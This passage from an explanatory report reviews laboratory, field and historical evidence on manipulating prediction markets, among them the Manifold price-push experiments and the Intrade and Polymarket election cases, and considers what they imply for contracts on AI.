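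The experiment had three sessions of 20 three-minute periods. Two had no manipulators, but in one of these each trader received 450 units, so that the market held as much money as when a manipulator was active. The third had a manipulator in 16 of the 20 periods. In each session the experimenters measured how closely average prices, and then forecasts, followed the price that the clues justified.

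| Correlation with the justified price | Ordinary market | Extra cash, no manipulator | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters' investments | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

Extra money alone did not make the price uninformative. With manipulators in the market, the price carried almost no information about what the traders knew, and forecasters who relied on it did no better than chance. The range in the last cell comes from three groups of ten forecasters. Those who had traded or forecast in an earlier session learned nothing useful. Newcomers did worse because their investments tended to go to the wrong event (a correlation of −0.51 with the truth).

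The manipulators had no common strategy. In the last four periods, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it toward the truth, and one kept it flat by accepting whatever offers the others made. Across all their periods, the manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the standing offers. The ordinary traders' offers stayed on the screen, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still gave some indication of the event. The five forecasters who earned the most followed that balance and mostly ignored prices, while the five who earned the least followed prices.

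Deck and colleagues therefore advise forecasters who suspect manipulation to look at the standing offers, but their own averages show how hard this would be. In markets without a manipulator, offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by about 1.9 when the share was worthless. In markets with a manipulator, the surplus was also about 1.9 when the share was worth 100, and it was 4 when the share was worthless. A forecaster who did not know whether a manipulator was present could misjudge the share's value. A manipulator who knew that people were watching the offers could also post misleading ones.

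Heavy trading might be a warning sign of manipulation. Periods with a manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with about 16 in periods without one, and prices stayed closer to 50. On a public platform, though, news and wash trading also raise volume.

The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, even though they had no reason to care about profit. Ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average in those periods. Because one side's loss was the other's gain, the manipulator's average return was about 18%. Knowing the true event must have helped them. In AI markets, the closest parallel is a company that has fixed a launch date and wants its rivals to expect a different one. An outsider pushing up the price of a contract on next month's leaderboard would not have that advantage.

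This is the strongest laboratory evidence that manipulation can work, but it comes from one session per treatment. The 20 periods in a session are not independent, because the same eight people traded in all of them. Those in the manipulated session may have been bad at pooling their clues. Prices were also inaccurate in the four periods when no manipulator was active, which gives this explanation some support. Average prices in those periods ranged from 56 to 63, while the clues justified 94, 80, 98.5 and 6. The traders may have been wary of a manipulator who was not there, or done badly for other reasons.

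The markets without manipulators were not very accurate either. In one period of the baseline session, the average price was 71 when the clues justified 6. Across all periods without manipulators, the price averaged 71 when the share paid 100 and 61 when it paid nothing. With manipulators, the averages were 59 and 55. Manipulation therefore shrank the gap from ten points to four, though it might have done less damage in a market that was more accurate to begin with.

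The experiment by Deck and colleagues differed from the 2006 one in the manipulator's budget, pay and information, the number of manipulators, and what the other traders knew about the direction of the push. Because all of these changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered most. The budget is a plausible candidate, since the simulation by Smart and colleagues put the danger point at a similar level, about 40% of the money. In an AI contract with a few thousand dollars of standing offers, a third of the money would be a small sum for a company.

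### When decision makers suspect manipulation

An accurate price is of little use if the people it is meant to inform don't believe it. To study how people respond to the price, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan designed a market that worked very well without manipulators (*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, 2021). They ran 196 markets at the University of Exeter, over 14 sessions of 14 trading periods, with eight traders and four "managers" in each session.

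One of three states was true in each period, and each state had a security that paid 10 units if the state was true. Four traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other four learned that the other was. After two minutes of trading, the managers, who had seen every transaction price, voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, a wrong policy cost them 400, and the status quo paid 100. Voting for a policy therefore made sense only if a manager was at least 62.5% sure of the matching state.

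In about half the periods, two traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy that matched a state the two traders knew was false. In seven sessions, everyone learned whether manipulators were present. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that the chance of this was 50%.

| | Highest price was on the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
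|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people could not be sure | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people could not be sure | 68% | 58% | 43% |

The manipulators did more to obscure the truth than to make a falsehood convincing. They could usually raise the price of the security they favored to around 5 units, but in most markets the true security still traded higher. That was enough for them to earn an average of 605 units when their presence was known and 667 when it was not, compared with the 250 they could have had by doing nothing.

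The second row of the table shows how much managers lost by suspecting manipulation. Prices were as good a guide as in the first row, and a manager who always voted with the highest price would have earned 374 units on average. The managers' actual votes were worth 237. They could not know that their market had not been manipulated, so some caution was reasonable. But even across all the sessions in which they were unsure, including the manipulated periods, always voting with the highest price would have earned 242 units on average, while their votes were worth about 146.

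With manipulators present, managers' votes were worth about 78 units, less than the 100 they would have received by ignoring the market and choosing the status quo. Many voted against the highest price instead of choosing the status quo, which reduced their earnings when the gap between prices was large. In 25 of the 28 manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the next one, the highest price pointed to the true state.

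The evidence that suspicion alone does damage is weaker than the evidence that manipulators do. With seven sessions in each condition, the drop in right policies from 93% to 76% just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), although the rise in votes for the status quo from 2% to 13% was significant. Choo and colleagues also cite a separate experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, in which some participants had a reason to mislead. Markets outperformed group discussion, but both the participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

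Anyone who reads a Polymarket price is in the uncertain condition, because nobody announces which contracts have manipulators in them. An official who has heard that AI companies might push these prices could easily discount an accurate one. Someone who wants governments to ignore a forecast might therefore only need to spread the idea that others have manipulated the price.

### Trading rules and conditional contracts

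Some experiments varied the market's rules rather than a manipulator's pay. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested variants of Hanson's market scoring rule. Markets pooled information more accurately when traders took turns in a fixed order than when anyone could trade at any time. Theory predicts that traders will sometimes bluff, trading the wrong way early to profit from correcting the price later, and that they will bluff more when their clues are worth more together than separately. In the fixed-order markets, traders delayed more in such cases, as predicted, but did not bluff more. The predictions failed in the markets where anyone could trade at any time, which are closer to real platforms.

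*Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) studies traders who are unsure of the probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. It shows in theory, and confirms in an experiment, that the first price quoted by an uninformed market maker can affect how much of these traders' information the final price reflects. Traders face this kind of uncertainty on many long-run questions about AI, because there is no agreed way to estimate the odds.

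Conditional contracts can reward a trader for pushing a price away from what the trader believes is correct. Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers and runs a market for each on whether the project will finish on time if that developer is hired. The price is 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second, and a trader believes the first should be 70% and the second is right. Honest trading earns nothing, because the manager will hire the second developer and cancel all bets on the first. But if the trader buys the first contract up to 70% and pushes the second below 70%, the manager hires the first developer. The trader's underpriced bets on that developer then count, and the misleading trades in the other market are refunded.

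*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people recruited on Mechanical Turk would manipulate prices to influence a decision. Two urns stood in for the developers, and a computer looked at the prices before drawing a ball from one of the urns. Participants knew what was in each urn, and misleading the computer paid about five times as much on average as trading honestly. Manipulation was modest among the 398 people who traded alone against an automated market maker. Where it paid, the errors in the two prices added up to about 39 points, compared with 33 when there was no choice to influence. Across all rounds, prices favored the wrong urn about 22% of the time instead of 17%.

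Theorists had proposed that the decision maker should sometimes choose at random, so that a manipulator risks having to honor the misleading bets. In this experiment, people manipulated about as much as before, and the random choices raised the rate of wrong decisions from 22% to 40%.

In a second experiment, 186 participants traded in pairs, and Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. Their data don't support their conclusion that a second trader eliminates it, because the estimated effect, though close to zero, was too imprecise to exclude one as large as the six points in the first experiment. The participants also didn't care which urn the computer chose, whereas an AI company would care a great deal about a government decision that affected it. In earlier work by two of the same researchers, traders who had an outside interest in the decision manipulated the market.

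### Short sessions and small stakes

The laboratory studies mostly used students, though the urn experiment used online workers, and the payments were small. The Exeter subjects earned a little over £20 on average, the students in the robot experiment about €16, and the online workers about $2.50. Small stakes may make people careless about correcting a wrong price, and they also limit what a manipulator will do. In the experiment most favorable to manipulators, a manipulator could earn at most $12.50 from a single period.

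The short trading periods probably favor manipulation. Ordinary traders had two to five minutes to notice a wrong price, work out its cause and act, and nobody could join the market or bring in more money. A public contract may stay open for months, and a wrong price can attract new traders. Buckley and O'Brien (2013), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Malicious Manipulations on Prediction Market Performance*, moved closer to those conditions by splitting 72 contracts into two groups and having a malicious trader attack one group. The attacks reduced accuracy, but the other traders soon reversed most of the loss.

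Other features of the laboratory make a manipulator easier to resist than in a real market. Every subject knew the rules, the possible values and when the truth would come out, and the clues were reliable enough that the group could often work out the answer. Traders in a contract on when AGI will arrive have none of these advantages. The most recent sessions with paid manipulators described here, at Exeter, took place in 2018 and 2019, so the traders who had to see through the manipulation were all human. The only automated manipulator in these studies followed a fixed script and could not adapt when the subjects caught on.

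## Field experiments that moved real prices at random

On a public platform, unlike in a laboratory, nobody knows the right price. If someone buys heavily and the price then falls back, an analyst can't tell whether other traders corrected it or bad news arrived. If the price stays up, the buyer may have misled the market or may have been right.

An experimenter can separate a trade's effect on the price from the trader's knowledge by choosing trades at random. Random purchases carry no information about the events, so a price that stays high cannot be a sign of the buyer's good judgment. The contracts not chosen show what happened to similar prices without a purchase pushing them up. Comparing the two groups measures how long a push lasts, so the experimenter doesn't need to know what the price should have been. Economists have tried versions of this method at racetracks, in a small election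 market and on Manifold. The effects faded within minutes at the racetracks and within a day or so in the election market, but on Manifold they were still there after two months.

### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

All the money bet on a horse race goes into a pool. The track takes a cut and the people who backed the winner share the rest, so a horse's odds depend on its share of the pool. If $1,000 of the $10,000 bet on a race is on one horse, that horse has 10% of the pool. Another $500 on it raises its share to about 14%, and everyone at the track can see the odds change.

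*Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1998) tested whether other bettors would follow a large bet because they thought somebody knew something. The economist Colin Camerer bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, cancelled the bet before the race, and compared the horse with another that had similar odds beforehand. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money from other bettors toward the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled each bet about 12 minutes after placing it, and any visible effect ended at about 20 minutes.

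In an earlier working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (1996), Camerer concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. By 1998, his explanation was that some bettors had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. That is less reassuring, because the same manipulation could work in a market with more bettors who make that mistake.

Cancelling the bets also made it harder for the effect to last. When Camerer withdrew the $500, the odds automatically went back, so the effect could last only if other people had added money. If someone buys shares in a prediction market and keeps them, the price can stay up until others trade against it. The racetrack bets are therefore good evidence that bettors did not rush to follow a large bet, but weak evidence that they would have corrected one that stayed in place.

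### Fifteen bets on the 2000 election

The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs for research, let each person stake at most $500. About a thousand people traded there on the 2000 presidential election. One contract paid a dollar if its candidate won the most votes nationally, and another paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Because both depended on the same count, an experimenter could push the price of one and use the other as a comparison.

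Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, report trading on 11 dates, roughly ten days apart, beginning 110 days before the election. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favor, except on the last October date, when they sold everything they held. They traded one contract on seven dates and both contracts on four, for a total of 15 bets. The bets came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading in these markets.

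They designed the bets to succeed. They traded at 8:00 or 11:15 at night, when few people were watching and nobody could easily rule out fresh news. After the main purchase, they left standing offers close to the new price to support it. A typical bet equalled 28% of the average day's trading in the winner contract and nearly twice the average day's trading in the vote-share contract.

On average, the pushes raised the contract's price by 4% in the first half hour, or about two cents on a 50-cent contract. Half of the rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Pushes in the winner contract alone moved the price by about 7%, and other traders undid them within five hours. The comparison contract rose by only half a percent and soon fell back, so traders there apparently did not treat the push as news about the election.

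Some pushes took about a day to fade. These included the pushes on the four dates when Rhode and Strumpf traded in both contracts, as a person with real inside information would probably do, and the five pushes from October onward. Those five moved prices by 8% at first and still had about half their effect after five hours. Rhode and Strumpf had expected the opposite, because the market was larger by then. They suggest that people who joined late in the campaign had less experience and were easier to fool.

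Real news may also have contributed. On the last three dates, the Democrat's price in the winner contract had already moved three to six cents in the direction of the push during the three hours before it. Eleven trades are too few for random choice to even out such coincidences, as it would over hundreds.

The small number of trades also limits what the experiment could detect. The winner contract's price ranged over 3.8 cents on an average day, while the average push had added 2.5 cents after half an hour. After two hours, half of the effect remained, but it no longer differed significantly from zero. Rhode and Strumpf could not have distinguished a half-cent distortion lasting a month from ordinary price movements.

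### Pushing hundreds of Manifold markets

An experimenter needs many separate markets to detect small, slow effects. In August 2024, Manifold hosted well over 2,000, compared with 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi. Its users traded in mana, a play currency that cost $1 per 100. They could not turn it back into dollars but could donate it to charity at the same rate.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 yes-or-no markets to one of three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No shares in the second until it fell by five, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour from the day before each bet until 30 days after it, about 600,000 readings in all. AI was the most common topic, with 103 of the markets.

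Right after the bets, average prices in the Yes and No groups were ten points apart. In the plan they registered before starting, Rasooly and Rozzi guessed that other traders would shrink this gap to about three points within a week, but it closed much more slowly.

| Time since the bet | Gap between Yes and No groups | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | | |
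| 1 week | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

The gap combines an upward and a downward push, so a typical price was wrong by about half the gap, or nearly three points after two months. No bet cost more than 200 mana, about two dollars.

The 60-day estimate is the least certain. Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to stop at 30 days but added one more reading because the effect was still so strong. By day 60, 46 markets had settled, and their prices had gone to about zero or 100 regardless of earlier trades. Without those markets the gap was 5.9 points. The interval is wide enough that the recovery may have nearly stopped after the first week or continued at a fair pace.

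After a week, prices were a little over four points higher than in the untouched markets following upward pushes, and about three points lower following downward pushes. A larger upward effect would help a company that wanted to look like the leader, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.124). Rasooly and Rozzi also checked whether a bet in one market had affected others on similar topics. When they dropped the most closely related markets, the one-week gap was the same.

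### Which prices recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that prices recover faster in markets with more traders and in markets where traders have less need to learn from the price. To test the second prediction, they checked whether the same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting. For the other features, they compared markets above and below the median. The p-value in the last column is the chance of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to recovery.

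| Feature | Gap after a week, feature present or high | Gap after a week, feature absent or low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

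Every difference has the sign that the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, other traders undid 37% of the push in a week, and in the quarter with the highest total volume they undid 46%. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so popular markets may have recovered faster for some other reason, such as easier questions.

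In the plan for their second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi mention that only 104 of the 556 markets they had pushed had any trading in the 24 hours before the bet. In those markets, traders undid about half of the push within a week, compared with only about a fifth in the rest. Inattention therefore probably explains part of the persistence. But about half of the push remained even in the active markets, and the experiment cannot show whether traders believed the new price or had better uses for their mana.

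Other traders had little to gain from correcting the price distortion. Under the pricing formula in the theory section, a trader who undoes a five-point push that cost 200 mana, in a contract truly worth 50%, can expect to earn about ten mana, or ten cents. Automated programs that look for mispriced contracts do a large part of the trading on Manifold, but most of the distortion remained despite them.

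The value of mana also fell during the study. The trial's registry entry, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2023), updated after the experiment, dates the last bets to 22 April 2024. The next day Manifold announced that donations would soon be worth a tenth as much. In the following week, users made over a hundred times as many donations to the most popular charity fund as before. This is good evidence that traders cared about the value of their winnings. But users who gave away their mana could no longer bet against wrong prices, which may have slowed recovery in the markets whose prices Rasooly and Rozzi had moved that spring.

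### The same test with dollars

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem at about a dollar per unit, less a 5% fee. The trading page and pricing formula stayed the same, so Rasooly and Rozzi could repeat the test with money that people could withdraw.

They bet on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025, choosing at random, with equal odds, whether to push each price up or down. There was no control group. Their first paper was already circulating, and they worried that a string of five-point jumps would reveal the experiment, so they moved prices by four points. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175, for a total of $1,729.20.

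The gap between the groups began at 8 points, fell to 5.9 after one day, and was 4.6 after six days, so other traders had undone a little over 40% of the push. The estimate is rough because there were so few markets, and the true gap on the sixth day could have been from about 2 to 7.5 points. Rasooly and Rozzi planned to follow every market for a week, but Manifold closed most of the Sweepcash markets to trading on 13 February 2025. In the 89 markets with a seventh day of data, the gap was 3.5 points.

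Prices recovered faster than in the first experiment overall, but no faster than in the mana markets with recent trading, where traders undid 51% of the price change in a week. Switching from play money to dollars therefore made no visible difference, but the sums were small. If the average $15.72 bet moved a contract from a correct 50% to 54%, whoever pushed it back could expect to earn about 60 cents before the withdrawal fee. The experiment did not test what happens when correcting a price pays enough to interest a professional.

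### Why the experiments disagree

A horse race ends within minutes of the betting, and about half the money in Camerer's races arrived in the last three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf add that a bettor with inside information has good reason to wait, since an early bet worsens the odds and alerts others. A large early bet is therefore a poor sign of inside knowledge, and later bets can soon outweigh it. In a prediction market, a trader's price is fixed at the time of the trade, so an informed trader has less reason to wait, and a sudden purchase months in advance is a more believable sign of inside knowledge.

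Time to settlement explains much less of the difference between Iowa and Manifold. In Iowa, the six pushes from July to September had the smallest initial effect, and it faded completely within two and a half hours, although the election was between seven weeks and almost four months away. Many Manifold questions had a similar time to run.

Agreement among traders about the right price is a better candidate for explaining how long a push lasts. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers, who see similar races repeatedly, probably have similar ideas of what a horse's odds should be. In 2000 the Iowa traders all had the same polls to read. They could also check one contract against the other, and Rhode and Strumpf's pushes lasted longer when they moved both. The Metaculus comparison on Manifold suggests the same thing, because an outside estimate gives traders a reason to doubt a price that has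 just jumped. For a one-off question with no polls and no similar contract, the current price may be the best evidence a trader has, even if another trader moved it an hour earlier.

Iowa also drew more attention, with about a thousand active traders for a handful of contracts, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had attracted only 27 people by the time of the bet. Iowa used an order book, so once sellers had posted new offers at the old price, even a small purchase could bring the last traded price back down. On Manifold, moving the price back takes nearly as much money as moving it in the first place.

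The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, since only the Manifold experiment was large enough to detect a small remaining effect on prices after a month.

Later papers cite whichever result suits their argument. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), which estimates how much money it takes to move Polymarket prices, cites the Manifold work for the claim that deliberate trades can have effects that do not quickly revert. Dai and colleagues (2026) cite Rhode and Strumpf and describe the effects of documented manipulation attempts in the field as only transient. Both claims fairly describe the markets their sources studied, but neither is a safe rule for a contract on AI, which might have thousands of traders or a dozen.

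### What carries over to AI contracts

AI was the largest topic in the first experiment, but Rasooly and Rozzi do not report a separate result for it. Their rules also left out the two kinds of AI contract that people quote most. They excluded markets due to end within 30 days, which ruled out most bets on next month's top model, and questions that would not settle by the end of 2025, which ruled out nearly every question about the arrival of AGI. They expected such distant questions to be easier to manipulate, and left them out partly because other platforms had few like them. That reason is weaker now that Kalshi lists a contract on AGI before 2029.

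The Metaculus comparison suggests that prices in the monthly leaderboard contracts would recover faster, because the current ranking is also a public outside guide. Long-range AGI questions have no guide that good. Nobody has tested either kind of contract directly.

The choice of markets probably also made manipulation look easier. To save money, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded every market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by five points. On the other hand, they think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they placed only one bet per market, always of the same size, and never defended the new price. A manipulator could buy again whenever the price slipped, vary the amounts to make the pattern harder to spot, and pick questions where a rumor would make the new price plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest studying "manipulation through buzz",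 in which someone writes comments that persuade other traders to move the price.

A deep market could recover either faster or more slowly than the small ones. It could recover faster because traders can make more money by correcting it. By the formula used earlier, if someone spent $100,000 pushing a correct price of 50% to 55%, the traders who undid the push would have an expected profit of about $4,700, compared with ten cents on Manifold. That is enough to attract professionals, and the busier Manifold markets did recover faster.

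But those traders would have to stake about $90,000 to earn the $4,700, and they would lose the whole stake about half the time. This is one reason Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of the same size to last longer in a deep market, as the theory section explained. The slow recovery in the last weeks at Iowa, when the market was largest, fits their view, but inexperienced traders or real news would also explain it.

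Iowa's $500 limit also makes it a poor guide to a platform where one person can bet millions. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that strictly limit each trader's position. Such a limit stops a manipulator from buying repeatedly to hold a price, but it also stops a well-informed trader from betting heavily against the manipulator.

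Settling the matter would require moving the prices of a random sample of large contracts and tracking them for months. Rasooly and Rozzi considered this but judged it expensive and hard to organize, partly because few very large markets existed at the time. No independent team seems to have repeated their experiment, even on Manifold.

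## Suspected manipulation of election markets

In the experiments at the racetrack, in Iowa and on Manifold, economists chose their bets at random and had no stake in the prices. Parties, campaigns and rich supporters may want to move prices in election markets, and newspapers have accused them of doing so for more than a century. The suspected cases involve far more money than the experiments, but they have no comparison group, and almost nobody involved has admitted to manipulation.

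### Party money in New York

From 1880 to 1944, New York had a large, open market in election bets, centered on Wall Street. Betting commissioners held both sides' stakes and took 5% of the winnings, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily from early October. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that bets in 1916, the peak year, totaled $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Scientific polls did not exist before the mid-1930s, so the odds were the best forecast most voters had.

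Party politicians bet publicly on elections. Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York City, and Republicans on Wall Street both reputedly kept funds for this. In 1900 the Tammany leader Richard Croker made well-publicized bets on William Jennings Bryan, whom he did not favor. In 1916 Democrats complained that money was being sent to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson and discourage upstate farmers, who followed the New York odds. The Republican, Charles Hughes, remained the betting favorite but lost. Manipulation could explain this, but the election was very close, so the favorite could have lost without it.

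Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 odds quotations from 52 races for president, governor and mayor, and found 46 charges of manipulation in newspapers. In 19 of them, the accused had supposedly bet real money to shift the odds. The other 27 concerned wash bets, which confederates made with each other at false odds for publicity, and bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at unusual terms and withdrew the offer when anyone accepted.

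When newspapers reported a Republican push in a presidential race, the Democrat's price fell about two points that day and was back in its earlier range the next. When they alleged a Democratic push, the price rose about 12 points over two days, dropped sharply the day after and then drifted back. When Rhode and Strumpf added the state and city races, the Democratic effect was smaller at first but lasted longer. Five days after the charge, the price was still about five points above its level of the week before. They suggest that manipulation lasted longer in local races. However, half of the 19 charges came within four days of the vote, too late to show whether the price would have recovered, so the five-day figure rests on a handful of earlier cases.

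These numbers cover accusations of manipulation, and a price change may itself prompt an accusation. A party whose candidate's price drops on bad news has a good reason to blame manipulators. Rhode and Strumpf accept that real news could have caused the price movements they measured.

In their data on ordinary days, favorites were underpriced. This is evidence against regular manipulation by the favorite's supporters, who faced most of the accusations, because propping up the odds would have made favorites overpriced. Betting a dollar on the favorite at every quotation in the last 90 days of each race would have earned about 5% after commission. The return was about 19% in mayoral races, where Tammany's influence should have been strongest. Narrow favorites lost more often than narrow underdogs, which does fit manipulation, perhaps by parties that overpaid to make their candidate the front-runner.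 But the difference could be chance, and it did not appear in the mayoral races.

### An email to party members

Before the 1999 Berlin state election, the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* published daily prices from an online market in which each party's price represented its expected share of the vote. The Free Democrats, a small liberal party, stood at 4.23%, just under the 5% that a party generally needs to win seats. The party's local headquarters emailed its members to say that many citizens mistook the market prices for opinion poll results, and asked them to buy the party's contracts to raise the price in the last days before the election. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on election markets and television, reproduces the email.

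The economists Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel documented the case in 2004, and Choo and colleagues cite it as one of the few open attempts at manipulation. Its effect is much less clear. Trading in the party's contracts rose after the email, but so did trading in all the other parties' contracts. The researchers could not get complete data from the market named in the email, and nobody knows how much the members spent.

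Even this email leaves it unclear whether members who bought were manipulating the market or betting sincerely. It ended with the assurance that "we are all convinced of the success of our party", and a member who believed that could buy at 4.23% and expect to make money.

### Two raids on the Bush contract

TradeSports, a Dublin exchange, handled more than $15 million of trading on the 2004 US presidential election. Shares paid $10 if George W. Bush won, and the site quoted them on a scale from 0 to 100. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. New York time on Friday, 15 October, the price fell from 54 to 40, rose to 50 and then dropped to 10, all within about three minutes.

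Rhode and Strumpf obtained a record of every trade from the exchange, without the traders' names. About 4,400 shares changed hands during the plunge, for $21,000, at roughly a hundred times the normal pace. Five minutes after the selling began, the price was indistinguishable from its earlier level. An earlier, slower wave of selling on 13 September, totaling $40,000 in 14 minutes, had pushed the price down about 13 points. The price then took about 45 minutes to recover.

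A trader who sold Bush shares on 15 October and immediately bought them back would have lost at least $2,700. The same trades in September could have made up to $1,600, because the price recovered more slowly. If the sellers sold every share traded during each attack and held their positions until Bush won, they would have lost about $29,000 on the September position and $23,000 on the October one.

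TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the October plunge but did not say who. A *National Review* blogger, Donald Luskin, called the sales an attempt "to sway the election towards Kerry", and the financier George Soros was rumored to be the seller. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* covered the story. Rhode and Strumpf point out that if the seller wanted publicity, the attack was cheap and successful, since a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000. But much of the coverage was about suspected manipulation, so it probably didn't persuade many readers that Bush was losing.

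### Holding up Romney's price

Buying everything on offer makes the price jump, but it falls back as soon as others post new offers. A trader can instead hold the price still by leaving large standing offers in place, as someone did in 2012 on Intrade, an Irish exchange whose odds were among the most closely watched in that year's US presidential campaign.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyzed every trade in Intrade's presidential market, which handled more than $230 million of bets. The records identified traders only by account number. One account, which they call Trader B, bought Mitt Romney's contracts and sold Barack Obama's, and almost never did the reverse. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks. It placed half of its bets in roughly the last six days, and lost $6.9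 million when Obama won.

At about 3:30 p.m. on election day, Intrade had standing bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. To push Obama's price above 71, a trader first had to buy every contract offered below that price, which would have cost more than $100,000 even in the evening. Few traders could have tried this, because they could not send money to Intrade at short notice.

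Obama's price was broadly rising on Betfair, a British exchange, as news came in, but it barely changed on Intrade. Trader B spent more than $375,000 between 7:30 and 9:00 p.m. to hold Intrade's price in place. When the polls closed at 9:00 in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, Trader B withdrew and Intrade's Obama price quickly rose to Betfair's level. About an hour later Trader B returned, supporting a lower Romney price, and the gap reopened.

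For months, Obama's price had been five to ten points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Traders could in principle have closed the gap by buying Obama on Intrade and selling on Betfair, but they would have needed a full deposit on each exchange, and Betfair's bets were in pounds. Rothschild and Sethi think Trader B probably sustained a modest distortion for several days and a larger one in the last few hours, but they do not attribute the whole gap to the account.

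Trader B's $6.9 million loss overstates the expected cost of the distortion, because Romney could have won. Trader B paid about 33 cents per dollar of potential payout on about two million $10 contracts. If Betfair's price was right, the overpayment was roughly $1 million to $2 million, which is closer to what a manipulator planning the same trades would expect to lose.

Rothschild and Sethi considered several motives. Trader B may have expected Romney to win, but Betfair was a cheaper place to bet on him, although Americans had difficulty using it. Trader B may also have been hedging an investment elsewhere. In 2004, stock index futures had risen and fallen with Bush's chances, so a bet on a Republican could have offset a bet against the stock market. But that link no longer held in 2012, when Obama's price fell from 71 to about 66 during his disastrous first debate and the index slipped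 slightly instead of rising. For the same reason, an attempt to lift the stock market by pushing up Romney's price would have failed, though Rothschild and Sethi could not rule out that Trader B had bet on a narrower group of shares.

The remaining explanation is that Trader B had a political motive. Donors, volunteers and voters may give up on a candidate who seems to be losing, and a few million dollars is little compared with the $2.6 billion that the 2012 presidential campaign cost. Rothschild and Sethi call Trader B a likely manipulator, but they doubt that the trades helped Romney. People could see Betfair's prices, and they were posting pictures of Intrade's strange order book online that same afternoon.

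On the morning of 23 October 2012, a large order raised Romney's price from just under 41 cents to almost 49 in a suspected manipulation attempt, according to *When Predictions Become News*. The price soon fell back, and the media barely noticed. Nobody has confirmed who placed the order.

### The French trader of 2024

In the weeks before the 2024 election, a French trader bet heavily on Donald Trump at Polymarket. Smart and colleagues put the total at $45 million and write that the bets temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. On 30 October his odds were 67%.

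People had some reason to suspect manipulation. Trump's lead on Polymarket looked much larger than his lead in the polls, one person had supplied a lot of the money behind it, and supporters and newspapers were repeating the number. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some observers saw the bets as an influence campaign, while others saw a bettor who was convinced that Trump would win. The gap between the market and the polls is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small lead in votes can mean a large lead in probability.

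Polymarket said that the trader had "extensive trading experience" and was not acting nefariously. The trader had also paid for private polls, and the bets made money when Trump won. *When Predictions Become News* finds little reason to suspect manipulation, though its author has consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket.

The private polls are the best evidence that the trader was sincere, because someone who only wants to raise a price has no need to pay for a better estimate of the outcome. Trump's victory is much weaker evidence. If the right probability had been 55% instead of 67%, the price would have been 12 points too high, but Trump would still have been more likely than not to win.

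In the model by Smart and colleagues, a large trader's motive makes no difference to the price error, so a sincere trader can distort a price as badly as a manipulator. For estimating Trump's chances, the quality of the private polls therefore matters more than the trader's motive.

### Why a price chart cannot reveal the motive

After a large purchase, the price may fall back or stay up whether or not the buyer was right. The price chart also cannot show whether the buyer believed in the bet.

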